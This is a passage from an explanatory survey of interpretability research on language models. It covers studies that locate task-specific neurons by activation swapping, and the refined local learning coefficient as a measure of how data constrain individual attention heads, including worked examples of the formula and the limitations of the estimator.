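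Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much clearer separation with a different way of choosing units. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated how much swapping each neuron's activation between the two problems would change the answer, and selected the top 0.1 per cent. They then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did each of the other tasks:

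| Neurons selected for | Drop on other tasks of the same kind (%) | Drop on tasks of other kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling the neurons selected for one kind of task hurt that kind of task most, which is a double dissociation. Neurons selected for another task are also a stricter control than random neurons, because they matter for something. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions do not come from vocabulary alone, though GPT-2 is not an untrained baseline.

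The result for language seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units, but the two studies selected different things. Contrasting "the key is" with "the keys are" picks out neurons that help choose a grammatical form, while contrasting sentences with non-words may pick out anything needed to read. Han and colleagues' replacement values could also matter, because they come from a similar problem and preserve most of the information about the sentence. But they report similar results with zeros and averages, so this is unlikely to be the main reason. Like the earlier studies, theirs measures contribution in place, so it does not show whether the neurons for physical reasoning could solve a physical problem with the others switched off.

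### How tightly data constrain a head

Researchers can study an attention head without removing or isolating it. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of how freely one head's weights can vary before the model's predictions get worse, called the refined local learning coefficient. The other weights keep their trained values, and the head still receives its inputs from the rest of the network.

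Let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the model's error by less than t. The coefficient is

λ = − log₂ [ V(t/2) / V(t) ], as t approaches 0.

Suppose a head had a single weight, and moving it a distance w from its trained value raised the error by w². The error would rise by less than t for any w between −√t and √t, so V(t) = 2√t. Halving t divides this range by √2, which gives λ = 1/2. If the error rose by only w⁴, λ would be 1/4, because the weight could move further for the same small rise in error. With two weights that each raise the error by the square of the distance, the weights can move within a circle of area πt, and λ is 1. Specifying the weights of a head with a higher coefficient therefore takes more information.

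The coefficient is separate from how much the head matters, so a head with a simple but essential job can have a low one. If the error rose by 100w² instead of w², the permitted range would be ten times narrower, but halving t would still divide it by √2, so λ would still be 1/2.

In practice, the researchers estimate the coefficient by

estimate = nβ × (average error at nearby settings − error at the trained setting).

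They generate the nearby settings by repeatedly adjusting the head's weights with small gradient steps and random noise, while a penalty of strength γ pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The constant nβ sets how strongly the error restricts the movement. They use the adjusted weights only for measurement, not to retrain the head.

The estimate depends on how steeply the error rises. If the error rises by c·w², the estimate is nβc / (2nβc + γ). With nβ = 10 and γ = 20, for example, the estimate is 0.25 when c is 1 and 0.45 when c is 9, although the exact coefficient is 1/2 in both cases. A difference between two heads' estimates may therefore reflect their importance as well as their complexity.

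Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate during the training of a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feedforward layers. Heads of the same type had similar curves. The estimate was low for induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, and higher for heads that had memorised many common sequences of tokens.

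To study specialisation, the researchers kept the trained model but measured its error on computer code instead of the full mixture of training text. Two induction heads had almost identical values on the full mixture, but one had a clearly higher value on code. The researchers then ablated each head to find which tokens' predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, more of these tokens involved punctuation and special characters. This independently supports the interpretation that the head specialises in code, though the researchers gave examples and did not measure a difference in skill.

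The coefficient describes the head's role in the trained network, not what the head could do alone. In this model, one second-layer head helps to match brackets. For nested brackets, it depends on signals from first-layer heads, so its coefficient could change if those heads changed, even if its own weights stayed the same. The other heads' activity can also change while the other weights are held fixed. If a later head compensates for a change, as in self-repair, the error rises less and the estimate may be too low.

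The method also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the error, which the researchers cannot verify. The assumption is especially doubtful for code, since the model was trained on a wider mixture of data. If adjusting the weights improved the model's predictions of code, the estimate could be negative. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their exact values.

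Later work asks which particular tokens affect a component. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines a component's susceptibility to a token as

susceptibility = − covariance( component's behaviour, error on that token − average error ),

calculated over nearby settings of the weights. It estimates how the component would respond if that token, in its context, became slightly more common in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) used such measurements to explain why some heads respond unusually strongly to particular datasets. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, earlier work on a transformer with three million parameters used susceptibilities to link repeated patterns in text to the heads that continue them. That model is thousands of times smaller than the ones in which Han and colleagues found separate groups of neurons.
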